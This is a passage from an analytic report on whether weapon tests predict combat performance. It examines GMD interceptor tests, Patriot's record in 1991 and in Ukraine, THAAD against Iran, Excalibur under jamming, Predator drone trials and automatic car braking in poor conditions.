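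The time of day affects the infrared sensors, because an object in sunlight gives off a different signal from one in the Earth's shadow. In the first four tests, the testers planned the collision for two to four hours before sunset, with the sun behind the kill vehicle. They tried a night launch in IFT-10 in December 2002, but the kill vehicle did not separate, so they learned nothing about its performance in the dark. In Lewis and Grego's list, every successful interceptor up to 2019 took off in daylight. The FTG-12 interceptor took off just after 6:30 on a December morning, according to The War Zone's *This Is Exactly How The Latest Ballistic Missile Defense Test Worked*. That was shortly before sunrise in California, but the target was far out over the Pacific and may have been in sunlight or in shadow.

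The tests used few decoys, and these looked unlike the warhead. In the first tests the only decoy was a round balloon, which appeared much brighter to the infrared sensors than the cone-shaped warhead, and the system had a description of both beforehand. In IFT-3 the balloon may have helped the kill vehicle find the warhead. A faulty instrument left the kill vehicle pointing the wrong way, and it began homing on the bright balloon, which brought the warhead into view. DOT&E thought the kill vehicle would probably have found the warhead anyway by way of the carrier craft.

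Some later tests had fewer decoys than earlier ones. Two tests in 2002 used three balloons each, but FTG-02 and FTG-03a, in 2006 and 2007, used none, and the balloons in FTG-05, in 2008, failed to deploy. The first three intercepts by kill vehicles of the types in service therefore took place without working decoys. In 2014, FTG-06b succeeded against a target accompanied by two balloons and its last rocket stage. The target in FTG-12 also carried countermeasures, which the Missile Defense Agency has not described. The agency's video of FTG-15 shows that the mock warhead was very steady. A North Korean warhead might wobble or tumble. Its infrared signal would then flicker, which would make homing harder.

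In 2000, DOT&E had suggested getting less predictable decoys from an existing Pentagon programme, in which young engineers and officers with no training in missile defence built countermeasures from published literature and parts on general sale. Such a team comes close to an adaptive opponent, except that it does not see the results and try again. As of 2004, no intercept test planned up to 2007 included the simple but more challenging countermeasures that worried DOT&E.

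No intercept test has used more than one attacking missile. GAO reported a plan to fire two interceptors at two targets in fiscal 2007, but no such test appears in Lewis and Grego's list. FTG-11 used two interceptors against one target. With a single target, the system does not have to divide its radars and interceptors among several warheads or find the next warhead among the debris of the last one.

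### How the testing office judged realism

In August 2000 DOT&E concluded that the results supported further development but not deployment, and made 50 recommendations. The agency acted on most of the recommendations about flight tests, although many of the changes came after the system entered service. It did much less about the recommendations on ground tests.

DOT&E also approved nine criteria for operational realism. In its review of fiscal 2008, *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense (GMD)*, it found that the FTX-03 test fully or partly met seven of them, which it considered adequate for a system at that stage. FTX-03 used real radars, real crews and a real target missile, but simulated the interceptor. A test can therefore do well on these criteria without providing any evidence that the kill vehicle works.

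A realistic test can also be easy. DOT&E's review of fiscal 2009, *Ground-Based Midcourse Defense (GMD)*, judged that FTG-05 was adequately realistic: four operational sensors tracked the target, and soldiers in Alaska launched the interceptor from California by remote control. It also called the target and the scenario "uncomplicated". An uncomplicated target is realistic only if the enemy can't build anything better. A 1999 US intelligence estimate, which Lewis and Gronlund quote, concluded that countries such as North Korea and Iran could have countermeasures by the time they first flew their long-range missiles.

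DOT&E reported for three years running that flight tests would "not support a high level of confidence" in GMD's limited capabilities. But in February 2009 its director, Charles McQueary, objected to a news article that reported him as saying the defence probably wouldn't work. In testimony printed in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Future of Missile Defense Testing* (2010), McQueary stood by the wording in his reports, that GMD had shown a limited capability against simple long-range threats from North Korea.

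The claim has grown only slightly since then. Gilmore (2015), a later director, referred to "small numbers of simple" missiles from North Korea and Iran, and added that the interceptors needed to become substantially more reliable. After FTG-15, DOT&E extended the claim to small numbers of missiles with intercontinental range and simple countermeasures, provided the full sensor network was working. It made much the same claim in its 2024 and 2025 reviews.

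Both recent reviews explain why the claim has not been expanded further. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal 2024 found that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than for operational realism. It also found that flight tests, ground tests and simulations had all covered too narrow a range of countermeasures, jamming, debris and raid sizes (the number of missiles arriving together). The 2025 review repeats the criticism and adds that enemy missiles are developing faster than the targets and computer models that represent them. In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan over a lack of resources for future flight tests. The agency has since received full funding for one replacement test ship and partial funding for a second, which settles one of the main objections. GMD took part in the 2025 flight tests through a simulated engagement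 that used radar data on a real target.

### The agency's case for simulation

The Missile Defense Agency says that its intercept tests provide data to "anchor" simulations. Engineers simulate an intercept test, compare the simulated and actual results, and correct the model. They can then use the model to study engagements that would be too expensive or dangerous to fly. SpaceNews reported that in 2009 the agency divided the open questions about GMD into nine areas for simulation and six that needed flight tests.

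Cost is a good argument for this approach. In Lewis and Grego's list, each test since 2008 with a listed cost came to between $210 million and $360 million. Showing a 90% success rate with 95% confidence would take 29 successes in a row, which at $210 million each would cost about $6 billion and cover only one set of conditions. Space debris also constrains testing. The early tests took place at an altitude of 230 km to limit the spread of fragments, although a real engagement could take place above 1,000 km.

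The agency can also say that its tests have become harder. Since 2001 it has replaced the beacon with operational radars, put military crews in charge, and tested against faster and longer-range targets. James Syring, its director in 2017, called FTG-15 an "exact replica" of a North Korean attack, except that it took place farther south. Grego and Wright agree that the test's geometry resembled an attack on Alaska but consider such an attack unlikely, because North Korean missiles are too inaccurate to hit small targets there reliably.

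Simulation can't replace the missing flight tests, because models need checking against the conditions they are meant to cover. According to DOT&E's 2024 review, independent evaluators had approved more than 90% of the models of sensors and other parts of the defence for ground tests, but not the newer models of enemy missiles or the models of debris after an intercept. To check the debris models, the agency has to fly targets with realistic payloads. DOT&E also says that it cannot fully assess the wider missile defence network, to which GMD belongs, without a detailed simulation of the whole network. The agency stopped funding that simulation project in fiscal 2024 and had not resumed by the end of fiscal 2025.

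### Failures in easy conditions

Despite this help, eight of the 20 tests failed. Lewis and Gronlund found that every failure up to 2002 came from a malfunction or poor quality control, and they argued that nothing else could have gone wrong because the testers had designed each test to succeed. The later failures fit this pattern. The agency's list includes faulty software settings, a silo arm that did not retract and a guidance error, but no case of a kill vehicle chasing a decoy.

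These results reflect poorly on the system, but they support testing in easy conditions. If IFT-10 had used ten convincing decoys, the kill vehicle would still have failed to separate, and the expensive decoys would have yielded no information. The CE-II kill vehicle failed twice in 2010 and succeeded in 2014, after engineers made several repairs.

Because of those repairs, the overall success rate of 60% is a poor estimate of how the newest interceptors would perform, even on the same range. The CE-II Block 1 has succeeded in all three of its tests, but so few tests show only that its reliability is at least about 37%, at one-sided 95% confidence. The interceptors in service have also differed from one another, which DOT&E said in 2009 made their effectiveness harder to judge.

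Most of the tests were harder than war would be in one respect. Syring pointed out that the agency fired one interceptor in FTG-15, while real crews would fire several. If each interceptor has an independent 70% chance of success, at least one of two would hit 91% of the time, and at least one of four more than 99% of the time. But kill vehicles of the same design can share a fault, and a decoy that draws one away may draw away the others. Firing more interceptors therefore helps much less against a well-designed decoy than against random breakdowns. The tests have measured random breakdowns to some extent, but they have hardly measured performance against well-designed decoys.

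More evidence on the current interceptors may come slowly. Northrop Grumman, which makes their boosters, described FTG-12 as the last flight test on the programme's schedule. Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, reports that the interceptors' planned successor, the Next Generation Interceptor, has passed two key tests ahead of a design review but is 18 months late because of motor problems.

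## Patriot, THAAD and Excalibur against opponents who adapt

GMD's whole record comes from tests, because nobody has fired a long-range missile at the United States. Three other American weapons have been used in combat against enemies who tried to defeat them. Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) shoot down shorter-range missiles, and Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers itself to a target by GPS. None needs a human to guide it after launch, and Patriot can also fire automatically.

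### Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War

Patriot's designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, and the Army gave it the ability to intercept missiles only in the late 1980s. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to a US Army history of the war, describes two early tests. In 1986 a Patriot intercepted a Lance, a short-range American missile, and in 1987 one intercepted another Patriot that imitated a newer type of missile. The 1986 test showed that Patriot could knock a missile off course but was unlikely to destroy its warhead.

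The PAC-2, an improved Patriot interceptor, had a faster fuse and larger fragments. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a Congressional Research Service review, reports that the Army called the PAC-2's engineering tests against missiles completely successful. But when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, only three PAC-2 missiles existed. The Army disconnected them from their test instruments and flew them to Saudi Arabia, still labeled "experimental" on their sides.

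Iraq's main missile was the Al-Hussein, a Soviet Scud that Iraqi engineers had lengthened to fly farther. *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis's 1992 testimony for GAO, puts its speed at about 2.0 to 2.2 km per second, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 for the Soviet missile that Patriot was meant to stop. The Army adjusted Patriot's software for the higher speed in less than a week. Lengthening the missile also weakened it, so it often broke into three pieces on the way down, and five missiles could look like fifteen on radar. Iraq seems to have created these decoys by accident, but the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* found that crews had fired at least 45% of the war's 158 Patriots at debris or false targets.

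Official claims of success fell steadily. The first two figures below come from Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* and The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992). Most of the others come from the committee and Hildreth.

| Who made the claim | Scuds intercepted or destroyed, of those engaged |
|---|---|
| General Norman Schwarzkopf, the US commander | 33 of 33 |
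| President George H. W. Bush, 15 February 1991 | 41 of 42 |
| Testimony to Congress after the war | 96% |
| Army, December 1991 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| Army, April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel; "high confidence" in 25% overall |
| GAO, September 1992 | Strong evidence for about 9%, weaker evidence for another 16% |

The early claims were so high partly because a Patriot could not detect whether it had hit anything. It exploded near the point where the computer predicted the target would be, and the system reported a "probable kill". According to the Army, the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance at which the fragments were likely to destroy a warhead. Defense One (2023) reports that the first celebrated hit, on 18 January 1991, was against a false radar target caused by interference from nearby jets.

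High-speed cameras film each interception on the Army's range in New Mexico, but the Army had no such cameras in the Gulf, so it relied heavily on reports of damage on the ground. One of its two main sources assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless somebody found damage, although some units had not looked. Davis found that its evidence on damage came from one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when soldiers had often filled in the crater.

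In *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), GAO accepted evidence such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. *The Global Missile Defense Race*, Cotton and Lewis's survey of missile defence tests and combat worldwide, counts 44 Patriot engagements in the war, so GAO's 9% is about four of them. GAO found that no data existed to settle whether the other Patriots had hit or missed.

The harshest critics also had weak evidence. Theodore Postol of MIT studied television footage of about 25 attempts and concluded that all but two to four had missed by hundreds of metres or more. The analyst Peter Zimmerman replied that a Scud travels 35 metres between video frames, so a Patriot will always seem to explode too late. That could explain an apparent miss of tens of metres, but not one of several hundred. But GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported that experts considered the footage unreliable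 as proof of a miss.

Patriot later improved. The Army reported that Patriot stopped eight of nine Iraqi missiles in 2003 and probably the ninth, although these missiles were simpler than those used in 1991. DOT&E reported that Patriot intercepted all five targets in its 2017 flight tests.

### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a rounding error that grew while the computer was running.

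After Patriot's radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next and examines only a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer converted into seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, and the computer had room for only 24 bits, so each tick lost about a ten-millionth of a second. At 36,000 ticks an hour, the error grew by 0.0034 seconds an hour. The range gate was out of place by the accumulated error multiplied by the Scud's speed, which was about 2,000 metres per second in GAO's figures.

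| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot lost its target once the range gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

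The Army had expected Patriot batteries to operate in one place for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, they stayed in fixed positions to guard airfields, ports and cities, so the enemy could benefit from the error without adapting. A one-hour trial would have shown a shift of 7 metres, too small to lose a missile. Repeating the trial many times would not have revealed the problem, because long running times had a weight of zero in the formula at the start.

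On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours of running. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems for so long, and did not work out when the error would make Patriot useless. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" but did not say how long that was. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

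Extra instrumentation would have helped here. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders refused to use the recorders for fear that they would shut the system down. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to look for other problems caused by long running times.

### Russian ballistic missiles in Ukraine

In Ukraine, Patriot faces an opponent that can change its missiles between attacks. Russia's main ballistic missile there is the Iskander, and the Kinzhal is a version launched from aircraft. *Iskander* (2025), by two analysts at the London defence think tank RUSI, uses a Ukrainian researcher's record of attacks since September 2022.

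| Period | Missiles counted | Fired | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to 24 October 2025 | Iskander and Kinzhal | 939 | 227 | 24% |
| Start of 2025 to the summer | Iskander and the North Korean KN-23 | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June to September 2025 | Iskander and KN-23 | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | Iskander | 78 | 14 | 18% |

The Financial Times reported a sharper drop, from about 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September. *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*, a Missile Matters newsletter article about that report, dates the 6% figure to October, but this doesn't fit RUSI's count for most of October.

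Few attacks had an interception rate near the 24% average. Ukraine intercepted none of the 593 Iskanders and Kinzhals fired in 273 of the 345 attacks. In the other 72 attacks, it intercepted 227 of 346, or 66%. RUSI says that attacks often end with either every missile intercepted or none.

By RUSI's count, Ukraine had six Patriot batteries for the whole country, so many missiles landed where no Patriot could reach them and shouldn't count as Patriot failures. Ukraine publishes how many missiles were fired and how many were intercepted, but not how many it tried to intercept, which is needed to calculate Patriot's success rate. RUSI tried to get closer to that rate by looking only at places known to have a Patriot launcher, such as Kyiv and Odesa. It still found a decline, with no monthly interception rate above 30% in 2025.

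Missile Matters adds that Ukraine was short of interceptors and probably fired only one at each missile, instead of two or three as before. It puts a single interceptor's reported success rate before the drop at 60 to 70%. If that rate was 65% and misses are independent, firing one interceptor instead of two would cut the overall rate from 88% to 65% with no change in either side's technology. But the shortage already existed in August, when the overall rate was higher, so it does not explain the sudden drop.

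RUSI compares three explanations for what Russia may have changed:

- **Steeper flight paths.** A missile that climbs higher and falls more steeply arrives faster, which leaves less time to intercept it. The force available for turning grows with the square of speed, so a missile at twice the speed can turn with four times the force. Steep paths also cost range, and Russia had been attacking more targets within 150 to 200 km of territory it held. Against this, the newer PAC-3 interceptor has hit faster targets in tests. Ukraine's older type may be more vulnerable.
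- **Better decoys.** The Iskander can release six decoys. Reports of a Russian software upgrade would fit decoys that respond to an interceptor's radar, but there is no firm evidence for them.
- **Larger or better coordinated attacks.** RUSI finds this unconvincing, because Iskanders often hit targets that no other missile was attacking, and Ukraine seems to do better when more of them arrive together.

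The US Defense Intelligence Agency also blamed changes to the missiles. TWZ's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* quotes it as saying that Russian improvements let missiles change trajectory and manoeuvre. Patriot's software has to predict where the target will be, as the Sergeant York's computer had to with swerving aircraft. In the agency's examples, Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles on 28 June 2025, but shot down or otherwise stopped seven of 13 on 9 July.

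CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* supports RUSI's doubts about large attacks. In data up to October 2024, the type of missile predicted interception much better than the number fired. Ukraine stopped 84% of the missiles and drones in that dataset, but most were slow drones, so the overall rate doesn't reflect its weakness against ballistic missiles. Both studies depend on Ukrainian military reports, which CSIS warns may exaggerate or conceal.

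Missile defences with a low average interception rate can still offer some protection. RUSI argues that because they sometimes stop every missile and sometimes none, a Russian planner can't calculate how many missiles will guarantee a hit. Russia can try again when an attack on Ukraine fails, but in a war with NATO it would need to be sure of destroying certain targets early.

By August 2026 the shortage had become severe. TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury* describes Ukraine as short of Patriot interceptors and unable to shoot down Russian ballistic missiles. An interception rate measured in these conditions depends more on supply than on how well an interceptor works.

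### THAAD in the wars with Iran

THAAD intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes than Patriot. Its first six intercept tests, from 1995 to 1999, all failed. After a redesign, it hit all 12 of its targets between 2007 and 2015, and its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, advertised a "100% success rate". As the earlier calculation showed, 12 straight successes support only the claim that reliability is at least about 78%. Cotton and Lewis, who count 16 straight successes, add that officials can call off a missile defence test because of bad weather or a technical problem without recording a failure.

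Iran had already changed its tactics before THAAD reached Israel. *Shallow Ramparts*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute study, compares two Iranian attacks in 2024. In April Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones, and about nine ballistic missiles hit Israel. The drones and cruise missiles were slow, so the defenders had hours of notice. In October Iran fired only ballistic missiles, more and better ones than in April. It launched them together so that the defenders could not reload, and aimed most of them at one air base, Nevatim. Of these missiles, 44 or 45 got through, including 32 at Nevatim, compared with four there in April.

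The United States then sent two THAAD batteries to Israel. In the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran fired about 500 ballistic missiles, and the institute reports only 50 to 60 identified impacts. Israel counted about 550 missiles and says roughly 90% of the missiles and drones were intercepted. The institute gives THAAD some of the credit, but Israeli aircraft were also destroying launchers and blocking the tunnels where Iran stored its missiles. No Iranian attack in that war was as large as the one in October 2024, so in this respect the defenses had an easier task than they might have had.

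The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in what the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. According to TWZ, the US Army stopped more than 1,200 missiles and drones, and regional defences as a whole, including those of Israel and Arab states, stopped over 1,500 ballistic missiles and 6,000 drones. Success rates can't be calculated from these totals because officials did not say how many missiles and drones got through. In a July 2026 assessment for CSIS, *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, Park judged the interception rates "high—though not perfect". Some attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases, but they didn't reduce American and allied operations.

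The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, reached a much harsher verdict in *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice* (2026), which argues that cheap Iranian drones exposed Patriot and THAAD as expensive failures. Its best evidence is an attack in the first days of the 2026 war that destroyed a THAAD radar at an air base in Jordan. A THAAD battery cannot search for or track targets by itself without that radar, so its interceptors were useless however well they had flown in intercept tests, which begin with a working radar that nobody is attacking.

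POGO is also right that the test record was old. THAAD's last flight test with an interceptor was in fiscal 2019, and the Pentagon cancelled later ones because the batteries were busy in the Middle East. The batteries were designed for 120-day deployments with 17 hours of combat a day, and they had been working there for longer than that. The Patriot failure at Dhahran shows why extended use needs to be tested separately.

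The argument from drones is weaker. By POGO's own figures, THAAD can't easily engage anything below about 40,000 metres, and Iran's Shahed drones fly no higher than about 4,000. THAAD wasn't designed to stop these drones, so one that gets past it shows a gap in the overall defence. POGO also counts a drone attack on Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, the deadliest for Americans in the war, as a likely failure of Patriot or THAAD. It infers that one of the two systems covered the port, but survivors said their unit was "unprepared to provide any defense".

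THAAD seems to have been part of a defence that worked against the ballistic missiles it was built to intercept. Nobody has published a success rate for THAAD alone, and the 1991 claims about Patriot give reason for caution about figures from the side that fired the interceptors. But the count of impacts in Israel is more detailed evidence than Patriot's early defenders had, and it suggests that THAAD's tests predicted its combat performance better than Patriot's tests had.

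The defence used many interceptors to achieve these results. American forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors in June 2025, about a quarter of those bought since 2010. TWZ reports CSIS estimates that the US THAAD stock fell from 452 before the 2026 war to about 250 at the ceasefire in April, and the Patriot stock from about 2,300 to 1,030. Crews often fire several interceptors at one target, so an enemy who keeps attacking can deplete the stock and eventually lower the success rate without improving its missiles.

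### Excalibur and Russian jamming

The most widely quoted example of adaptation in Ukraine comes from Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In testimony to a House subcommittee (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024), he said that Excalibur hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, because Russia had adapted its jammers. A footnote credits Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at RUSI, but doesn't give the number of shells fired or explain how the hits were counted.

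The exact figures are uncertain. Defense One (2024) quotes Patt as saying that the same fall took "a few months". He also said that a Ukrainian radio lasted about three weeks before it needed reprogramming, but in his written statement he gave three months.

The Washington Post published better evidence of the decline itself in May 2024, when it described confidential Ukrainian assessments based on direct observation of the shells' impacts. The share of Excalibur shells that hit their targets fell from more than half in early 2023 to less than 10% several months later. According to the assessments, GPS jamming caused the drop. The final rate is uncertain because, according to the same assessments, crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and nobody saw where many of them landed. Ukraine eventually stopped using Excalibur, and the United States stopped sending it.

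Jamming may not be the full explanation. Some guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, even though they do not rely on GPS, and the newspaper could not establish why.

The JDAM, a kit that adds satellite guidance to ordinary bombs, surprised Russia in February 2023, but within weeks it was missing by anywhere from 20 metres to more than a kilometre. An improved version arrived in May. Russia increased its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, though it was above 60% for much of the year. The GBU-39, a small guided bomb that Ukraine received in November 2023, hit its target almost 90% of the time in assessments that ran to April 2024. By then Russia had had only a few months to study it, and Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

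The Pentagon told the newspaper that it had expected Russian jamming to defeat some guided weapons. Ukraine has also adapted, for example by sending drones to destroy known jammers before it fires guided rockets.

### Success rates that change with time

If the opponent adapts, the success rate r(c) in the opening formula also depends on the date. Even if a tester measured Excalibur's 70% correctly, that figure could have been useless to a commander two months later.

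A weapon's reliability then depends partly on how quickly its developers respond. Suppose its reliability falls at a constant rate from 70% to 6% over six weeks, then stays at 6% until a software update restores it to 70%. Suppose also that the enemy takes six weeks to defeat each update.

| Time between updates | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 59% |
| 6 weeks | 38% |
| 12 weeks | 22% |

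The weapon and the enemy are the same in all three rows. The numbers are only illustrative, because real enemies may learn faster the second time or run out of cheap countermeasures. But Patt reports a similar pattern among Ukrainian drone units. Those with their own programmers succeed about 50% of the time, while those that wait for a company to change the software struggle to reach 20%. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as skill.

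Testers can measure part of this before a war by letting an adaptive opponent defeat the weapon and timing how long developers take to get a working fix to the troops. The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran 15 days after the Army received the Israeli data. Patt estimates that a new weapon in Ukraine stays most effective for about two weeks.

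## A drone and automatic car brakes in bad weather and darkness

Excalibur became less accurate because Russian forces learned to jam it. Rain, ice and darkness can lower a success rate just as much, though they don't adapt to a machine as an enemy does. There are records from both the test range and actual use for the Predator, an American surveillance drone, and for the automatic emergency brakes on ordinary cars.

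### The Predator's operational test

The Predator is a slow drone that can fly for up to 24 hours and send back live video. A pilot on the ground handles take-off and landing, but the aircraft can follow a programmed path by itself the rest of the time. DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) describes the Predator's operational test, which the Air Force's test agency ran in Nevada in October 2000. The testers collected reliability data over several months of training flights, flew two sorties to test particular missions, and then tried to watch the battlefield continuously for seven days. They used four aircraft, one control station and 58 people, as the Air Force planned to do on a real deployment.

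Real weather grounded the Predator three times. Together with a 24-hour loss of access to the range, this cut the flying time to nearly half of what the testers had planned. The Predator had wings that seep de-icing fluid, but a commander barred them from the test after the programme office discovered an unsafe flight profile. Without these wings, the aircraft couldn't pass through cloud and often had to stay close to base.

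In other ways the test was easier than war. The crews regularly trained over the same ranges. *RQ-1 Predator Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Test Support Plan* (Kilmurray, 2000) states that, for the two mission sorties, crews would have coordinates, descriptions and diagrams of the target areas, and a pilot qualified to direct air strikes would help them in the control station. It also states that "threats will not be considered", because the Air Force had not yet established tactics for these missions. The search-and-rescue exercise dealt better with the problem of known targets. An airman playing a survivor would give the Predator different amounts of help, from hiding to using a radio, mirror, flare and coloured panels, so that the testers could see how much help the crew needed to find him.

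DOT&E judged the Predator "not operationally effective or suitable", mainly because it fell short of the Air Force's written requirements.

| What the Air Force needed | What the test found |
|---|---|
| Coverage of an area 400 nautical miles (740 km) away for 75% of the time, excluding weather delays | About 60% at best, by extrapolation |
| Target locations within a set margin of error | Errors about twice the margin |
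| Good images from 30,000 feet (9 km) away | Only in daylight, or from closer |
| Flights of at least 20 hours | Preventive maintenance due every 19.4 hours on average |

The 60% figure relied on a procedure in which a second aircraft takes over before the first one leaves. The Air Force developed this procedure solely for the test, and a commander stopped Predators from using it shortly afterwards. The 75% requirement excluded weather delays, so bad weather doesn't explain the shortfall. DOT&E counted weather as a separate fault because even rain interfered with strike support, search and rescue, and continuous coverage.

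The Air Force's test agency judged the same test less harshly. It found the Predator effective, "but not without limitations and difficulties", and suitable despite problems with reliability and maintenance. The two offices agreed on what had gone wrong but disagreed about how much it affected the missions in the requirements.

*Drone, Inc*, by the campaign group CorpWatch, cites further test data in which the infrared camera detected 21% of wheeled vehicles and correctly identified 5%. It attributes these results to flying at 30,000 feet, but the Predator's ceiling was 25,000 feet, so 30,000 feet is probably the distance between the camera and the target.

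### The Predator in service

Predators were among the first American equipment sent to Central Asia after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* (2002) reports that at least three crashed in the Afghan theatre, two of them because ice formed on their wings in cloud. The aircraft could have flown above the weather, but its cameras did not produce good enough images from that height. The test had identified both the icing problem and the camera limitation that together led to these two losses.

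The Pentagon had lost about 20 Predators by March 2002, most of them over enemy territory according to an Air Force official.

Even so, the people who used the Predator in Afghanistan liked it. One Air Force general told the magazine that his reaction to DOT&E's report was, "That's very interesting, because it's working well with us." The clearest success was with AC-130 gunships, large aircraft that fire artillery shells. Their crews could watch the Predator's video on the way, so they no longer had to circle the target first to get their bearings. A senior officer said that after one practice round, the pair hit nearly everything they aimed at. These are users' opinions, and the magazine gives no count of missions or hits.

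The armed version's record is less certain. In trials about a year earlier, 12 of 16 Hellfire missiles fired from Predators scored direct hits on old tank hulks. The magazine cites reports that, in the war, armed Predators fired at a convoy carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, and missed.

DOT&E explained that the Predator seemed to do better in service because commanders used it "well within known limitations", including its limits in bad weather. Its crews had also found workarounds for many faults, though the workarounds were often cumbersome. Commanders had shifted the weights q(c) in the opening formula towards conditions the aircraft could handle.

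Keeping a drone on the ground in bad weather raises the success rate of its completed flights but reduces the number of days on which it returns useful pictures. Suppose a drone returns useful pictures on 90% of flights in clear weather and 20% in bad weather, and that 70% of days are clear. If it flies every day, it succeeds on 69% of flights. If it flies only on clear days, it succeeds on 90% of flights, but the commander gets useful pictures on only 63% of days. Flying only on clear days loses fewer aircraft and may well be better for a commander who can wait for the weather to clear, but it fails a commander who promised troops continuous cover. The Predator could therefore fail to meet its requirements and still be worth having.

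### Automatic brakes on the track and in the rain

Drivers have less freedom to wait for good conditions. Automatic emergency braking uses sensors and cameras to watch for obstacles ahead, and brakes if a collision is imminent. Nearly all new American cars have it, partly because of a voluntary pledge by 20 manufacturers in 2016. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, helped broker the pledge. Its *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes how little the pledge required. A car qualified if it could cut its speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h), or by 5 mph in both.

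The tests at 12 and 25 mph came from IIHS's original rating scheme, in which a car drove towards an inflatable model of another car. By the end of 2022 every vehicle in the scheme was earning the top rating, so IIHS dropped the scheme, according to *Automakers Respond Quickly to New IIHS Front Crash Prevention Test*, a Cars.com article. But IIHS found that only about 3% of rear-end crashes, and 1% of fatal ones, resembled the test and happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. IIHS had no record of the cars' actual speeds, so it used speed limits, which are an imperfect guide.

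IIHS began rating pedestrian detection in 2019, at first only in daylight. The test uses a dummy, set speeds and dry pavement. IIHS keeps these conditions fixed so that buyers can compare cars fairly, which they couldn't do if it rained during only some of the tests. The rating does not estimate how often the brakes would work on a wet road.

In 2021, the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, tested automatic braking on a closed course by having cars approach a stopped vehicle in simulated moderate to heavy rain (AAA release in Michigan Business Network, *Rained Out*, 2021). A later study, AAA (2024), compared older and newer cars instead of weather conditions.

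| Speed | Collisions in simulated rain (2021 study) | Collisions by 2017–18 cars (2024 study) | Collisions by 2024 cars (2024 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mph | – | 27% | 0% |
| 25 mph | 17% | 53% | 0% |
| 35 mph | 33% | 67% | 0% |

The collision rate in the rain roughly doubled between 25 and 35 mph. The distance a car needs to stop also roughly doubles, because it grows with the square of the speed, and (35/25)² is about 2. A system that notices an obstacle late is much less likely to stop in time at the higher speed.

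The older cars in the 2024 study hit the target more often than the cars in the rain did. The two studies used different cars, and the differences between cars were large, so this comparison doesn't show that rain helps. Measuring the effect of rain requires testing the same cars in wet and dry conditions. The 2021 percentages are also weak evidence of how cars designed since then would perform.

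### Pedestrians in daylight and on unlit roads

Crash records give better evidence about darkness than any test track could. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, an IIHS study, compared vehicles with and without pedestrian detection, using models on which it was an optional extra. The study measured pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle per year, and also compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system could not affect. The second method helps because people who pay for safety equipment may drive less, or more carefully. That should reduce both types of crash, whereas effective automatic braking should reduce only pedestrian crashes.

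IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that vehicles with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes that caused injuries. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2022) breaks down the results by lighting conditions, using data from more than 1,500 crashes.

| Light | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | About 32% lower |
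| Night, lit road | About 33% lower |
| Night, unlit road | No difference |

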